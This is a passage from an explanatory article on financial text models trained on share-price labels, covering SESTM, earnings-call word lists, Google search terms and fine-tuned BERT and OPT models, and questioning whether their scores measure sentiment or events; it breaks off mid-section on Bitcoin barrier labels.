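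Deleting near-identical posts would not be enough to solve the problem. When the smaller collection was split at random, 35 of the 149 test tweets closely resembled a training tweet, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. But it also classified 102 of the other 114 correctly, a far higher share than on later tweets. Posts about the same event share names and topics even when they are written independently.

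A random division inflates the result only sometimes. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compares random and chronological divisions of financial headlines, using a score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For headlines about clinical studies, the model's score was 4.2 times as high with the random division as with the chronological one, and the model did little better than chance on a final test. For headlines about mergers and acquisitions, the random division did not raise the score, and the model still worked on the final test.

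Zhang and Zhang recommend keeping all posts about one event on the same side of the train/test split and always testing on a later period than the training data. With hourly labels, leaving a gap of at least an hour between the two periods also makes sense, so that no price movement contributes to both.

### Search terms that should not work

Even with a clean split, some words will match the price by luck, and a dispute about Google searches shows how convincing such a match can look. In *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets* (2013), Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley tested a trading rule on 98 search terms. The rule was to sell the Dow Jones index for a week if searches for a term rose above their recent average, and to buy it otherwise. Using the term "debt" from 2004 to 2011 would have returned up to 326%, according to Warwick Business School's *Tobias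 Preis finds out if Google can predict the stock market*. An appealing explanation is that worried people look up debt before they sell their shares.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, asked how well irrelevant search terms would predict the market. They judged each term by its t-statistic, the average weekly return divided by its standard deviation, times the square root of the number of weeks. A term with no predictive power scores outside ±1.95 about 5% of the time. In the original study, "debt" had scored 2.3, but "color", for which nobody offered an explanation, had scored 2.2.

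They then ran almost the same rule on 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. "Moon Patrol", an arcade game, scored 2.7, while "bone cancer" and "Shelby GT 500" each scored 2.4. Luck easily explains these scores, since among 400 terms with no predictive value, about 20 should fall outside ±1.95 and about three outside ±2.7. The best of 98 such terms would typically reach about 2.5, so the original score for "debt" was unremarkable. In the new test, which used a different share index, "debt" was not among the three best finance terms.

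Search data may still be useful. In *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014) acknowledge that the finance terms tended to score above zero, and they got promising early results with other terms. But they argue that hindsight may have helped the finance terms, because the original researchers found words related to finance with a Google tool that could not show which words had been related to it in 2004. From 2011 onwards, a strategy that combined all the finance terms made no further gains. With more sophisticated methods, search data predicted prices about as well as past prices did.

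Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, reran the "debt" rule on 2008 to 2017. The rule returned 95%, against 61% for holding the index, but it worked only from late 2008 to mid-2010. Random decisions had an 11.7% chance of beating it. Zhong and Raghib still believe that finance terms carry information, and their own method, which picked new terms every week, returned 499% before costs. They suggest that very specific terms, such as "Wells Fargo Bank", stop working sooner than general ones because they capture what briefly interests investors.

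"Timcook" is a specific term of this kind, and a similar control could test it. A researcher could shuffle the price labels between whole days, so that tweets from the same day stay together, and rank the words again. If the shuffled labels regularly produced words with a χ² as high as "timcook" has, there would be no reason to explain why Tim Cook's name predicts a fall.

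## News words weighted by stock returns

*Predicting Returns with Text Data* (Ke, Kelly and Xiu, 2021) describes SESTM (Sentiment Extraction via Screening and Topic Modeling), a method that also learns from prices which words matter, but uses millions of news articles instead of tweets. Proper nouns are deleted before training, so a name such as "timcook" could not become a Sell word. This leaves the ordinary vocabulary of business news. The method's predictions held up for 16 years of later data, rather than one month. The score could still be measuring something other than sentiment, even though it predicts returns that well.

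### From returns to a score

SESTM assumes that every article i has a hidden score pᵢ between 0 (most negative) and 1 (most positive), which Ke and colleagues call its sentiment. Two equations connect this score to things they can observe. One concerns yᵢ, the return on the company's shares:

P(yᵢ > 0) = g(pᵢ)

Here g can be any function that increases with p, so a higher score means a better chance of a price rise. The other equation concerns the article's words:

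dᵢ ~ Multinomial(sᵢ, pᵢO₊ + (1 − pᵢ)O₋)

The vector dᵢ counts how often each "sentiment-charged" word appears in the article, and sᵢ is the total of those counts. O₊ and O₋ are the probability distributions over charged words in wholly positive and wholly negative articles. An article with a score of 0.7 draws its charged words from a mixture of 70% O₊ and 30% O₋.

Neither equation says anything about attitude. If p stood for "good news for shareholders", the mathematics would be the same.

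The following invented example has four words, and half of all its articles accompany a positive return.

| Word | Articles containing it | With a positive return | Share | O₊ | O₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repurchase | 500 | 285 | 57% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| beat | 600 | 330 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| downgrade | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| quarter | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% | dropped | dropped |

The method first screens the words, keeping those that accompany positive returns unusually often or unusually rarely, so "quarter" drops out. In the real data, Ke and colleagues excluded rare words and set the cut-offs so that 25, 50 or 100 words passed on each side.

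It then estimates O₊ and O₋. The true scores of the training articles are unknown, so the method ranks the articles by return and uses each article's rank as its score. Among 1,000 articles, the one with the highest return gets 1 and the one ranked 300th from the bottom gets 0.3. For each word, the method fits a straight line that predicts the word's share of an article's charged words from the article's rank. The line's height at rank 1 is the word's entry in O₊, and its height at rank 0 is the entry in O₋. The method sets negative entries to zero and rescales each list to add up to 1. During training, an article's "sentiment" is therefore the rank of its return, so an admiring article about a company whose shares fell counts as negative.

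To score a new article, the method finds the p that maximises

(1/s) Σ dⱼ log(pO₊ⱼ + (1 − p)O₋ⱼ) + λ log(p(1 − p))

The first term measures how well p explains the charged words in the article. The second is a penalty that pulls the score towards 0.5, because a few words are weak evidence. If "repurchase" is the article's only charged word, the first term alone would give a score of 1, but with λ = 1 the score is 0.58. An article with only "downgrade" scores 0.40, and one with each of the three charged words once scores 0.50. Repeating "repurchase" ten times still gives 0.58, because the first term is an average over the charged words.

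An article that strongly praises a company's management and products but contains none of the charged words gets a neutral score of 0.5.

### Trading on the score

Ke and colleagues used articles from January 1989 to April 2020 from the Dow Jones Newswires, a news feed that many professional investors follow. They kept the 11,988,392 articles tagged with exactly one company. For training, they labeled each article with that company's return over three days, from the day before publication to the day after.

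They trained the model on ten years of news, tuned it on the next five and tested it on the year after that. They did this 17 times, moving all three periods forward a year each time, with tests running from February 2004 to April 2020. Each morning in the test period, a simulated trader bought the 50 shares with the highest scores and bet against the 50 with the lowest, holding each position for a day. The simulation counted only returns from after the articles appeared.

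Ke and colleagues compared SESTM with three other scores. RavenPack, a commercial provider, sells sentiment scores based on the same newswires but does not disclose its methods. The Loughran-McDonald dictionary is a list of 353 positive and 2,337 negative words compiled for financial texts.

The third comparison was a method by Jegadeesh and Wu (2013), in which people choose the words and prices set the weights. It takes the words in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary and uses regression to relate their frequency in a document to the company's return, relative to the S&P 500 share index, over four days. If Bⱼ is the regression coefficient for word j, its weight is

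wⱼ = (Bⱼ − average B) / standard deviation of B

The formula subtracts the average, so the weights add up to zero, and a word that people listed as negative can get a positive weight. Jegadeesh and Wu designed the method for companies' annual reports, so it may not suit daily news.

The table gives annualized Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's average return by the standard deviation of its returns. Equal weighting puts the same amount of money into every share, and value weighting puts more into larger companies.

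| Score | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, value weights | Average daily return, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SESTM | 4.21 | 1.24 | 0.32% |
| RavenPack | 3.26 | 0.73 | 0.19% |
| Jegadeesh and Wu | 2.92 | 0.79 | 0.21% |
| Loughran-McDonald | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.15% |

These figures leave out trading costs, which would be large because the SESTM strategy replaces about 94% of its holdings every day. With assumed costs of 0.1% for large companies and 0.2% for small ones, the best slower-trading version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.05. Much of the return came from small companies, whose prices moved by 0.46% on the day after the news, compared with 0.11% for large ones. The advantage over RavenPack with value weights is less certain, since it was 17% in an earlier version of the paper (Ke, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) and 70% in the 2021 version. Even so, results this strong over 16 years are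 unlikely to be due to chance.

The strategies also had little in common. RavenPack's returns and six standard risk factors explained only 15.6% of the variation in SESTM's returns, and a portfolio combining all four scores had a Sharpe ratio of 5.28. Ke and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different kinds of information. This counts against the idea that they all measure the sentiment of the news, but doesn't rule it out, because four rough measures of the same thing would also pick different shares and work better in combination.

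### Reading the word list

Ke and colleagues published the 50 positive and 50 negative words that passed the screening most often. "Undervalue" and "repurchase" passed as positive in all 17 rounds. Eight words passed as negative in every round: "shortfall", "disappointing", "downgrade", "tumble", "blame", "hurt", "plunge" and "slowdown". The rounds are not independent, because consecutive ones share nine of their ten training years. But the first and last rounds share none, so luck is unlikely to explain the words that passed every time.

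Some of the listed words express an attitude, such as "disappointing", "lackluster" and "terrific", but many others report events. "Repurchase" refers to a company buying back its own shares, which an article can report without praising anyone. "Downgrade" refers to an analyst lowering a rating. That usually reflects an unfavourable opinion, but the opinion is the analyst's and may only be that the shares have become too expensive. The published scores for the two words, 0.566 and 0.390, appear to be their screening shares. If so, about 57% of articles containing "repurchase" accompanied a positive return, against 39% for "downgrade".

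"Undervalue" is on the positive list, although company boards often use it to reject a takeover bid as too low. In these cases the share price has probably risen because of the bid. "Unsolicited", "tender" and "unanimously" are on the list too, which suggests that takeover news explains part of the pattern.

Other entries have even less to do with attitude. "Grace" is a negative word, probably because lenders allow grace periods for missed payments, since "waiver", "covenant" and "default" are also on the list. When Ke and colleagues included two-word phrases, "free copy" and "obtain free" were added to the positive list, probably because standard notices tell shareholders where to get merger documents. "Propane", "valve" and "infrared" passed in only six to nine of the 17 rounds, and may reflect good years for particular industries or luck.

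Journalists often use words like "surge", "jump", "tumble" and "plunge" to describe share prices, and the training label includes the day before publication. If an article reports that a share plunged yesterday, its label includes that plunge, so the word "predicts" a price movement that it describes. To see when prices moved, Ke and colleagues also calculated returns for imaginary traders who knew the scores in advance. The Sharpe ratio was 5.98 for the day before the news, 11.08 for the day of the news and 4.21 for the day after. The scores therefore partly reflect movements that had already happened. This circularity can't explain the profits in the main trading test, which used only later returns.

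Dictionaries compiled by people also contain event words, so scores based on them can also count a bad event as an unfavourable attitude. Of SESTM's 50 negative words, 29 are also negative in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, including "downgrade", "resign" and "subpoena". Only two positive words, "surpass" and "boost", match, partly because the dictionary has far fewer positive words than negative ones.

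In one robustness check, Ke and colleagues left out shares near the dates of their earnings announcements, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 4.21 to 3.59. They conclude that much of the information in the scores does not come directly from earnings reports. But buybacks, takeover bids and downgrades also happen outside those dates, so the remaining predictive power could still come mostly from events.

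The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business presented the research to the public in *Text-Reading Machines Can Predict Share Prices*. The article says a single word, such as "a well-placed 'undervalue'", can drive a share price up or down. The study provides no evidence for that, and the word may simply appear in reports of events that move prices.

### How the abstract lost the word "sentiment"

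Ke and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 version of their paper that SESTM extracts whatever in the news predicts returns, and does not separate sentiment from "objective information". They attribute this mainly to a lack of objective sentiment labels in their data. They still call the predictive signal "sentiment" to match earlier research.

The first version, Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2019), did not have this caveat in its introduction. It appeared in the 2020 version, and the 2021 version added the explanation about missing labels. The abstract changed as well:

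| 2019 | 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|
| extracts "sentiment information" | extracts "information" |
| "sentiment terms" | "terms" |
| "sentiment weights" | "prediction weights" |
| "article-level sentiment score" | "article-level predictive score" |
| "supervised sentiment model" | "supervised text model" |

All three abstracts contrast the method with "more common sentiment scores". The 2019 abstract describes the method's own output as a sentiment score designed for predicting returns, and the later versions drop the word "sentiment" from that description. The later wording is more accurate, because every step of the method depends on returns and none depends on a judgement about attitude.

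The 2019 version of the model assumed that an article's words and the share's return were independent once the article's sentiment was known. Under that assumption, "repurchase" could be associated with price rises only through sentiment, and the buyback itself could have no separate connection with the price. The later versions no longer list this among the model's basic assumptions.

Ke and colleagues prove that, given enough data and certain assumptions, the screening step finds exactly the "sentiment-charged" words. But they define neutral words as those with no association with the direction of returns. The proof therefore shows that the method can find words associated with returns, whether or not those words express sentiment.

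*Enhancing Investment Decisions with Sentiment Analysis* appeared in a statistics journal in March 2026. It previously circulated as *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, as Xiu (2026), one of its authors, confirms in a curriculum vitae. All three versions use the word "sentiment" in the main text and in the name SESTM, but only the published version has it in the title.

### When prediction is enough

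SESTM's designers could reply that this doesn't matter for a prediction tool. An investor wants to know which shares will rise, and a buyback announcement can be as useful as a journalist's praise. Removing event words to make the score a purer measure of attitude might make it less profitable.

This defence works as long as people use the score for prediction and judge it by how well it predicts later data. It also covers some research about markets. For example, Ke and colleagues found that prices moved by 0.36% on the day after fresh news but by only 0.22% after news that closely resembled earlier articles. They were studying how quickly prices absorb news, so their score had to capture information relevant to prices but did not have to represent anyone's attitude.

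The defence fails when someone uses the score to measure opinion. Suppose a company announces a large buyback in the same week that newspapers attack its treatment of staff. A high score might help a trader, but it would mislead a press officer who wanted to know whether the coverage was favourable.

The score also fails for some questions about investors. In the 2019 version of their paper, Ke and colleagues hoped that future research with their model would help explain how news influences investors' beliefs. That would often require knowing whether investors respond to an article's facts or its tone, and researchers can't separate the two using a score that mixes them.

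Later work has not always kept the distinction. The 2024 survey *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* describes SESTM's two word distributions as "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment" and groups the method with others that estimate news sentiment. In *On the impact of publicly available news and information transfer to financial markets*, Jazbec, Pásztor and colleagues (2020) define sentiment extraction as classifying the opinion expressed in a text, then use an extended version of SESTM to do it. Their study dates from the same month as the first version of the SESTM paper to include the caveat, so they may not have seen it.

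Jazbec and colleagues' results show why successful prediction is weak evidence about opinion. Trading on either of two sets of scores made money, but the two sets agreed no more than chance would predict about which companies had the most favourable news. Every day they bought the 20 companies in the S&P 500 with the highest scores, based on news from the open web, and bet against the 20 with the lowest. This strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.64 before costs, compared with 1.51 for the same strategy using commercial sentiment scores from the company Alexandria. On an average day, the two lists of 20 companies to buy had fewer than one company in common, about the same as the 0.8 expected from two random selections of 20 from 500. The scores came from different news sources as well as different models, so the lack of overlap does not show that either set was wrong about the articles it covered.

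Comparisons with ordinary sentiment tools can also mislead. Lin, Nakano and Takahashi (2026) score keywords from Japanese news headlines by market returns and call the results "sentiment lexicons". Investing with these lexicons worked better than investing with a ChatGPT-based sentiment analysis. That is a good reason to use them for investing, but it doesn't show that they measure sentiment better, because the researchers used returns both to create the lexicons and to judge them.

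### Extracting events first

Researchers can also train on returns without calling the result sentiment. *Choosing News Topics to Explain Stock Market Returns* (2020) labels articles with the return on the day of publication and uses the labels to find topics. Its examples are a fraud investigation, which may explain a fall, and a new product, which often accompanies a rise.

Li, Qiao and Zheng (2025), in *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability*, make events the explicit input. They used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to turn newspaper articles into short statements with a subject, an action and an object, such as "Walmart, raise, wage". This produced about 6.2 million events from 2003 to 2022. A second model represents each part of an event as a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and combines them:

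event = subject + action − object

The model then weights the day's events for a company, adds a vector for that company and predicts the next day's return. The company vector lets the model predict a gain for one company and a loss for another from the same event. The researchers call the output a predicted return, which is accurate because the training labels are returns.

The event model was tested on 2008 to 2022 by buying the fifth of shares with the highest predictions and betting against the fifth with the lowest. With daily predictions, this strategy returned 10.93% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78. Strategies based on RavenPack and the Loughran-McDonald dictionary had negligible or negative returns, while FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, returned 8.59%. When trading was delayed by one more day, the event model lost 3.1%.

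Li and colleagues conclude that sentiment adds little once a model has structured events, but their comparison has other differences too. Their model learned from returns and could treat each company differently, whereas the dictionary did neither. A fairer test would give a sentiment score the same training and company vectors. They also did not compare their model with SESTM, which already responds to event words. RavenPack's poor result may depend on the period, since its strategy also weakened after 2008 in the SESTM study.

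Starting from events makes the model easier to inspect. Li and colleagues estimated how much each event contributed to the predictions and found that "Walmart, raise, wage" usually raised the predicted return but sometimes lowered it. They suggest that a wage rise can signal confidence or higher costs. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and other events that day could also explain the difference.

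The format also discards information. One of the most influential events was "Macy's, report, sales", which omits whether sales were good or bad. The model may have learned how Macy's shares tend to move around sales reports, or it may have relied on other events that appeared alongside them. The inputs include names again, so the problem with "timcook" could return.

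## Earnings calls: words chosen by prices and words chosen by people

SESTM and the Loughran-McDonald dictionary differ in both how their words were chosen and how those words are weighted, so the trading results above cannot show how much the choice of words matters. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) made a closer comparison in *The colour of finance words*. They used share prices to select positive and negative words, then counted them in the same simple way as words chosen by people. Their texts were transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers present the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions.

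### Choosing words by judgement

Loughran and McDonald compiled their word lists for *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011) because finance researchers were borrowing the Harvard dictionary from psychology and sociology. That dictionary classes "tax", "cost" and "capital" as negative. In 50,115 annual reports, 73.8% of the words counted as negative using the dictionary were ones that Loughran and McDonald judged not usually negative in finance. Some merely identified an industry. "Mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative words in one report by Coeur d'Alene Mines.

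To replace it, they examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of annual reports and considered how companies would most likely use it. They regarded "increase" and "decrease" as ambiguous, since higher revenue is good and higher costs are bad. They also considered using the data to choose the words, but decided against it, arguing that if managers knew that a short list of words hurt share prices, they would avoid those words.

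Because Loughran and McDonald looked for words with negative implications in finance, their list mixes words for events with words that express attitude. They count "felony" as negative even in a sentence about an overturned conviction. They tested their lists partly against share returns but did not use prices to choose the words.

### Choosing words by price

García and colleagues used 85,530 calls held by 3,229 companies between 2005 and 2020. They labelled each call with the company's stock return minus the market's return, measured from the close on the day before the call to the close two days after it. They deleted names and the operator's remarks but kept the analysts' questions.

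Their method, multinomial inverse regression, comes from Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*. An ordinary regression would predict the return from the words, which is difficult with thousands of different words. An inverse regression predicts the words from the return. In the simplest version, if a call's return is y, the probability that a word spoken in it is word j is

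qⱼ = exp(αⱼ + φⱼy) / Σₗ exp(αₗ + φₗy)

Here αⱼ reflects how common the word is in general, and φⱼ is its weight, which measures how its use changes with the return. Suppose returns are in percentage points and "momentum" has a weight of 0.05. Relative to a word with a weight of zero, "momentum" is then 1.65 times (e^0.5) as common in a call with a 10% return as in one with a zero return. A word with a weight of −0.05 would be 0.61 times as common. The method also penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of many weakly supported words to exactly zero.

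Taddy scores a document by multiplying each word's weight by the word's share of the document and adding up the results. García and colleagues kept only the sign of each weight, because the Loughran-McDonald lists count every word equally.

A single run selects too many words that match returns by luck. García and colleagues therefore drew 500 random samples of 5,000 calls and ran the method on each. A word's score was the percentage of samples that gave it a positive weight minus the percentage that gave it a negative one. To be kept, a single word needed a score of at least 80 points, positive or negative, and a word pair needed at least 45. This left 75 positive and 94 negative words out of 16,384, compared with 347 and 2,345 in the version of the human lists they used. It also left 381 positive and 344 negative pairs out of 65,536.

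This filter removes words whose weight comes from a few unusual calls, but it cannot remove a pattern that runs through the whole collection, whatever the cause.

The name "sentiment" came with the method. Taddy uses it for any variable related to how a text is written, and acknowledges that this is broader than the usual meaning. In one example, the "sentiment" of a speech in Congress is the speaker's political partisanship. By this definition, the share return is the sentiment of an earnings call. García and colleagues cite this usage and add that they could have called their measure "soft information".

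### Attitudes, facts and customs

*Corporate Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes how Shimon Kogan and Vitaly Meursault sorted sentences from earnings calls by hand and trained a model to do the same. "We opened a new store in Washington DC" states a fact, "We had a great quarter" gives an opinion, and "We now turn to slide 13" does neither. They found that explaining returns after the call required both facts and opinions. A word list trained on such returns should contain both, and this one does. It also contains words that seem to reflect how people behave on these calls.

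| Word or pair | People's list | Price-trained list | What it seems to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue | absent | negative | fact (a problem) |
| momentum | absent | positive | fact and attitude (growth, described favourably) |
| operating leverage | single words only | positive | fact (profits growing faster than sales) |
| confident | positive | negative | attitude |
| against | negative | absent | depends on the context |
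| congrats | absent | positive | custom and attitude |
| question | negative | absent | custom |

"Leverage" often means debt, which might worry an investor. But in "operating leverage" and "expense leverage", it usually means that sales are growing faster than costs.

"Confident" is the clearest case of a word whose price-trained label is the opposite of the attitude it expresses. It had a negative weight in 80.4% of the samples and a positive one in 0.4%, which puts it exactly at the cutoff for the negative list. The reason may be the word pair "remain confident", which accounts for about 16% of the word's occurrences and is strongly negative, while "more confident" is mildly positive. Managers probably say they "remain" confident when investors have a new reason for doubt. "Good news" and "positive note" are also on the negative list, perhaps because speakers use them to introduce the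 one good result in a bad quarter.

"Against" probably seems negative in annual reports because companies use it there to describe lawsuits against them. In the earnings calls, it had a negative weight in 27% of the samples and a positive weight in 8%, which was far too inconsistent to pass.

Analysts often begin by congratulating managers on a good quarter, which explains why "congrats" and "great quarter" are positive. "Curious" is also positive, possibly because analysts say "just curious" before an easy question. The word pair "trying understand" is negative (the method drops words like "to"), which suggests that analysts ask for explanations after bad results. "Dead horse" is negative too, presumably because analysts apologise for "beating a dead horse".

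Congratulations express a favourable attitude, but companies usually publish their results before the call, so the analysts have often already seen the share price start to move. Some of these words may therefore come after the price change that they help to "predict".

The human list has a similar problem on earnings calls. Its most common negative word there is "question", because analysts ask questions. "Question" and "questions" together make up about a quarter of the negative words counted from the part of the human list that prices did not confirm.

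### How much of the price reaction each list explains

For their main test, García and colleagues chose the words again using only calls up to 2015 and applied them to 39,269 calls from 2016 to 2020. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that a regression accounts for. Every regression controlled for factors such as company size, industry and the change in earnings from the year before.

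| Added to the controls | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Words only on the human list | 2.1% |
| Price-trained word pairs | 4.5% |
| Words only on the price-trained list | 4.6% |
| Words on both lists | 5.4% |
| All three sets of single words | 6.5% |

These figures describe price movements around the call and are not forecasts that anyone could have traded on.

The 2.1% figure understates the human list's performance because it excludes the words on that list that prices confirmed. Those words alone raise the figure to 5.4%, but someone with only the human list could not have known which words they were.

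In the version trained on all the calls, the lists share 48 words, including "strong", "pleased", "weakness" and "decline". The 5.4% suggests that words on both lists are unusually informative, because this small group explains more than the roughly 2,600 other words on the human list. But it cannot show that attitude moves prices. García and colleagues selected the shared words for their association with returns, so they would be expected to do better than words that had failed that test. Some words, such as "loss", "delayed" and "shortfall", are also on both lists because they report bad news, which is a matter of fact rather than attitude.

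The controls compare earnings with the same quarter a year earlier, not with analysts' forecasts. Phrases like "exceeded guidance" and "below expectations" may supply this missing information, so much of the words' explanatory power could come from the facts they report. Adding the forecasts to the controls would show how much of that power remains.

When the regression included all three sets of single words, the negative words found only on the human list were associated with price *rises*. The word "question" may partly explain this, as it had a positive weight in 39% of the samples and a negative weight in only 7%.

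### Annual reports and newspaper articles

García and colleagues also tested the words from earnings calls on 76,922 annual reports and on *Wall Street Journal* articles about 189 companies. The table shows how the return changed, in percentage points, when a text's score on each list rose by one standard deviation.

| List | Annual reports | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Human only, positive | −0.14 | +0.10 |
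| Human only, negative | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Price-trained only, positive | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Price-trained only, negative | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Both, positive | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| Both, negative | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Price-trained pairs, positive | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Price-trained pairs, negative | −0.16 | −0.14 |

The newspaper results are more convincing than those for annual reports. In newspapers, every list had the expected sign, and the price-trained words explained 1.0% of the variance, compared with 0.7% for the words only on the human list. In annual reports, each list on its own explained 1.3% of the variance. The positive price-trained words and the pairs had a clear effect there, but the negative price-trained words did not. The positive human words had the wrong sign, although Loughran and McDonald designed them for this type of document.

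Some of the price-trained words therefore reflect more than chance patterns in one dataset. But the new texts are not fully independent of the calls, since they cover many of the same companies and years and often the same news. The price-trained list also includes "up", "down", "fell" and "slipped". Journalists may use these words to report the price movement itself, like "tumble" in the newswires.

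### Two price-trained lists with little in common

Two lists of sentiment words, both trained on share prices, have little in common. García and colleagues found only 2 of SESTM's top 50 positive words and 10 of its top 50 negative words on their own list. The matches include "repurchase", "shortfall" and "disappointing". The overlap is larger than chance, since 50 words picked at random from the 16,384 would be expected to match less than one word on either side. But if share prices revealed which words express sentiment, the two lists should largely agree.

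Differences in how the text was prepared could explain some of the gap. Ke and colleagues merged the forms of a word, so that "disappointment" counted as "disappoint", while García and colleagues kept them separate. An exact comparison of the two lists would therefore miss some matches.

The difference in return windows probably matters less. SESTM's window starts and ends one day earlier relative to the text, but both windows include the day of the event and the day after. García and colleagues also report that shorter windows did not change their results.

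The texts differ far more. Journalists have little reason to write "congrats", and managers rarely use "plunge" to describe their own results. A word can also mean different things in different documents. Loughran and McDonald (2020) point out in *Textual Analysis in Finance* that every annual report names the company's auditor, while a news story that mentions the auditor is usually bad news. They also note that "tumble" appeared only 371 times in decades of annual reports, compared with 140,029 times for "slowdown".

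The texts also cover different events. Newswires report takeovers, buybacks and analysts' ratings, while earnings calls concentrate on the past quarter and the outlook. The most likely explanation for the difference between the word lists is that each captures the kinds of news that move prices in its own source. The *Wall Street Journal* results fit this explanation, because words learned from calls can still be associated with returns in news even if other words there have stronger associations. Running the same method on both collections would show how much of the difference comes from the texts.

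### The dispute over human and machine lists

Loughran and McDonald accept that words chosen by a machine can predict returns better than a fixed list chosen by people. But they question whether those words capture sentiment or "firm attributes" that happen to go with good or bad outcomes. In their experience, machine-made lists contain too many words that merely identify a company or industry with unusually large returns, and the lists are unreliable on new data. They also repeat their warning that managers will avoid the words on a short list. A long list also makes it harder for researchers to keep only the words that gave the results they wanted.

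Their point about industries was about SESTM, but it also fits some of the word pairs from earnings calls. The negative pairs include "stable disease", "student starts" and "vessel revenue", which suggest drug trials, private colleges and shipping. "Aerospace defense" and "data centers" are positive. "Impact coronavirus" is negative and clearly dates from 2020. The single words are mostly more general, perhaps because they had to pass a stricter cutoff.

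García and colleagues reply that their method is open to inspection, since they have published their code, data and every word on their lists. They also argue that the lists are robust, because the words worked on five later years of calls and, to some extent, in other documents. A short list can also cover much of the text. The 57 positive words found only on the price-trained list make up 8.4% of the words in the calls, while the 329 found only on the human list make up 1.9%. Managers could still try to avoid the 94 negative words, but these include "not", "down" and "costs", which are hard to leave out of a call.

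This reply answers the criticism about fragility better than the one about sentiment, because the evidence for both lists comes from returns. Frankel, Jennings and Lee (2022), in *Disclosure Sentiment*, also found that machine learning did better than dictionaries on annual reports and calls, but they too used returns to assess sentiment. They cite Loughran and McDonald's 2011 paper as a precedent for doing so, which means the defenders of human lists helped establish this standard.

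*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested twelve sentiment tools against both human labels and returns. On Financial PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed, the Loughran-McDonald dictionary was right 64.3% of the time, while calling every sentence neutral would have scored about 61%. A word list compiled by people can therefore be a poor guide to how people read a sentence. Several language models scored above 90%, although some had trained on the same sentences.

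None of the twelve tools had a significant association with next-day returns after 221 earnings announcements by large companies. With so few announcements, a correlation below about 0.13 would not be significant, so a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the tools that agreed best with people were not clearly better at explaining prices. Bisharat and Hean did not test the price-trained list from earnings calls. Testing it would show how well words chosen for their association with returns match human judgements.

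Meanwhile, other researchers use that list to measure tone. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) counts its positive words (N⁺) and negative words (N⁻) in each call and calculates a "sentiment score":

(N⁺ − N⁻) / (N⁺ + N⁻)

The paper interprets higher scores as more positive language. By this formula, "We believe in this business and are confident about next year" gets −1, the lowest possible score, because "believe" and "confident" are both on the negative list. "I think cash flow increased" gets +1, the highest.

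## Language models fine-tuned on price movements

Unlike word lists, which treat "confident" the same way in every sentence, language models take context into account, and researchers now fine-tune them on price labels too. In *Sentiment trading with large language models*, Kirtac and Germano (2024) did this with BERT and OPT, a larger model from Meta, using 965,375 US news articles from 2010 to mid-2023, each about a single company. They gave an article the "sentiment label" 1 if the company's shares beat the market over the three days starting on the day of publication, and 0 otherwise.

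The models were tested on a random fifth of the articles and compared with the Loughran-McDonald dictionary and FinBERT, which was trained on human labels in the Financial PhraseBank. Neither the dictionary nor FinBERT was trained on returns.

| Score | Learned from | Correct three-day direction | t-statistic for next-day return | Trading gain, August 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | returns | 74.4% | 4.9 | 355% |
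| BERT | returns | 72.5% | 2.3 | 235% |
| FinBERT | human labels | 72.2% | 4.7 | 165% |
| Loughran-McDonald | human judgement | 50.1% | 1.9 | 0.9% |

FinBERT was not trained on return labels, yet it scored within 0.3 points of the BERT model that was. It also predicted the next day's return better. When Kirtac and Germano put both models' scores into one regression, FinBERT's t-statistic was 5.1 and BERT's was 2.0.

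One explanation is that favourable news and rising prices usually go together, so training on either label produces a similar model. Another is that both models respond to reports of events and price movements. As with SESTM, the label can include a plunge that the article reports, and a human annotator would also mark such an article negative. Kirtac and Germano did not examine which words moved the scores or compare the price-trained models with human readers, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

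The random split may have helped the two price-trained models, BERT and OPT, because articles about a company from neighbouring days have overlapping label windows. Kirtac and Germano removed only articles that closely resembled earlier ones. The trading period also falls almost entirely within the years that supplied the training articles, so BERT and OPT were probably trained on some of the news used in the trading test. FinBERT had neither advantage, so its 165% gain is more believable.

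Some of the published figures also need checking. A method's overall accuracy must lie between the share of rises it gets right and the share of falls it gets right. For the dictionary, those shares are 51.3% and 52.2%, but its stated accuracy is 50.1%.

In a later overview, *Large language models in finance*, Kirtac and Germano (2025) say that the field has no unified definition of financial sentiment. They define it as the attitudes, emotions and opinions that investors, analysts and the public express. Their 2024 labels do not fit this definition, because a label could change from 1 to 0 even if the text stayed the same.

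### Barrier labels for Bitcoin tweets

Moradi-Kamali and colleagues trained on price labels because they think past market reactions are a better guide to a text's impact than human readings. They started from CryptoBERT, a language model for posts about cryptocurrencies, and froze its first 11 layers to preserve most of what it had learned in earlier training on such posts.

Their labels depend on two price barriers and a time limit. If P is the Bitcoin price at the start of a window and σ is its recent volatility, the barriers are

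upper = P(1 + σFᵤ) and lower = P(1 − σFₗ)

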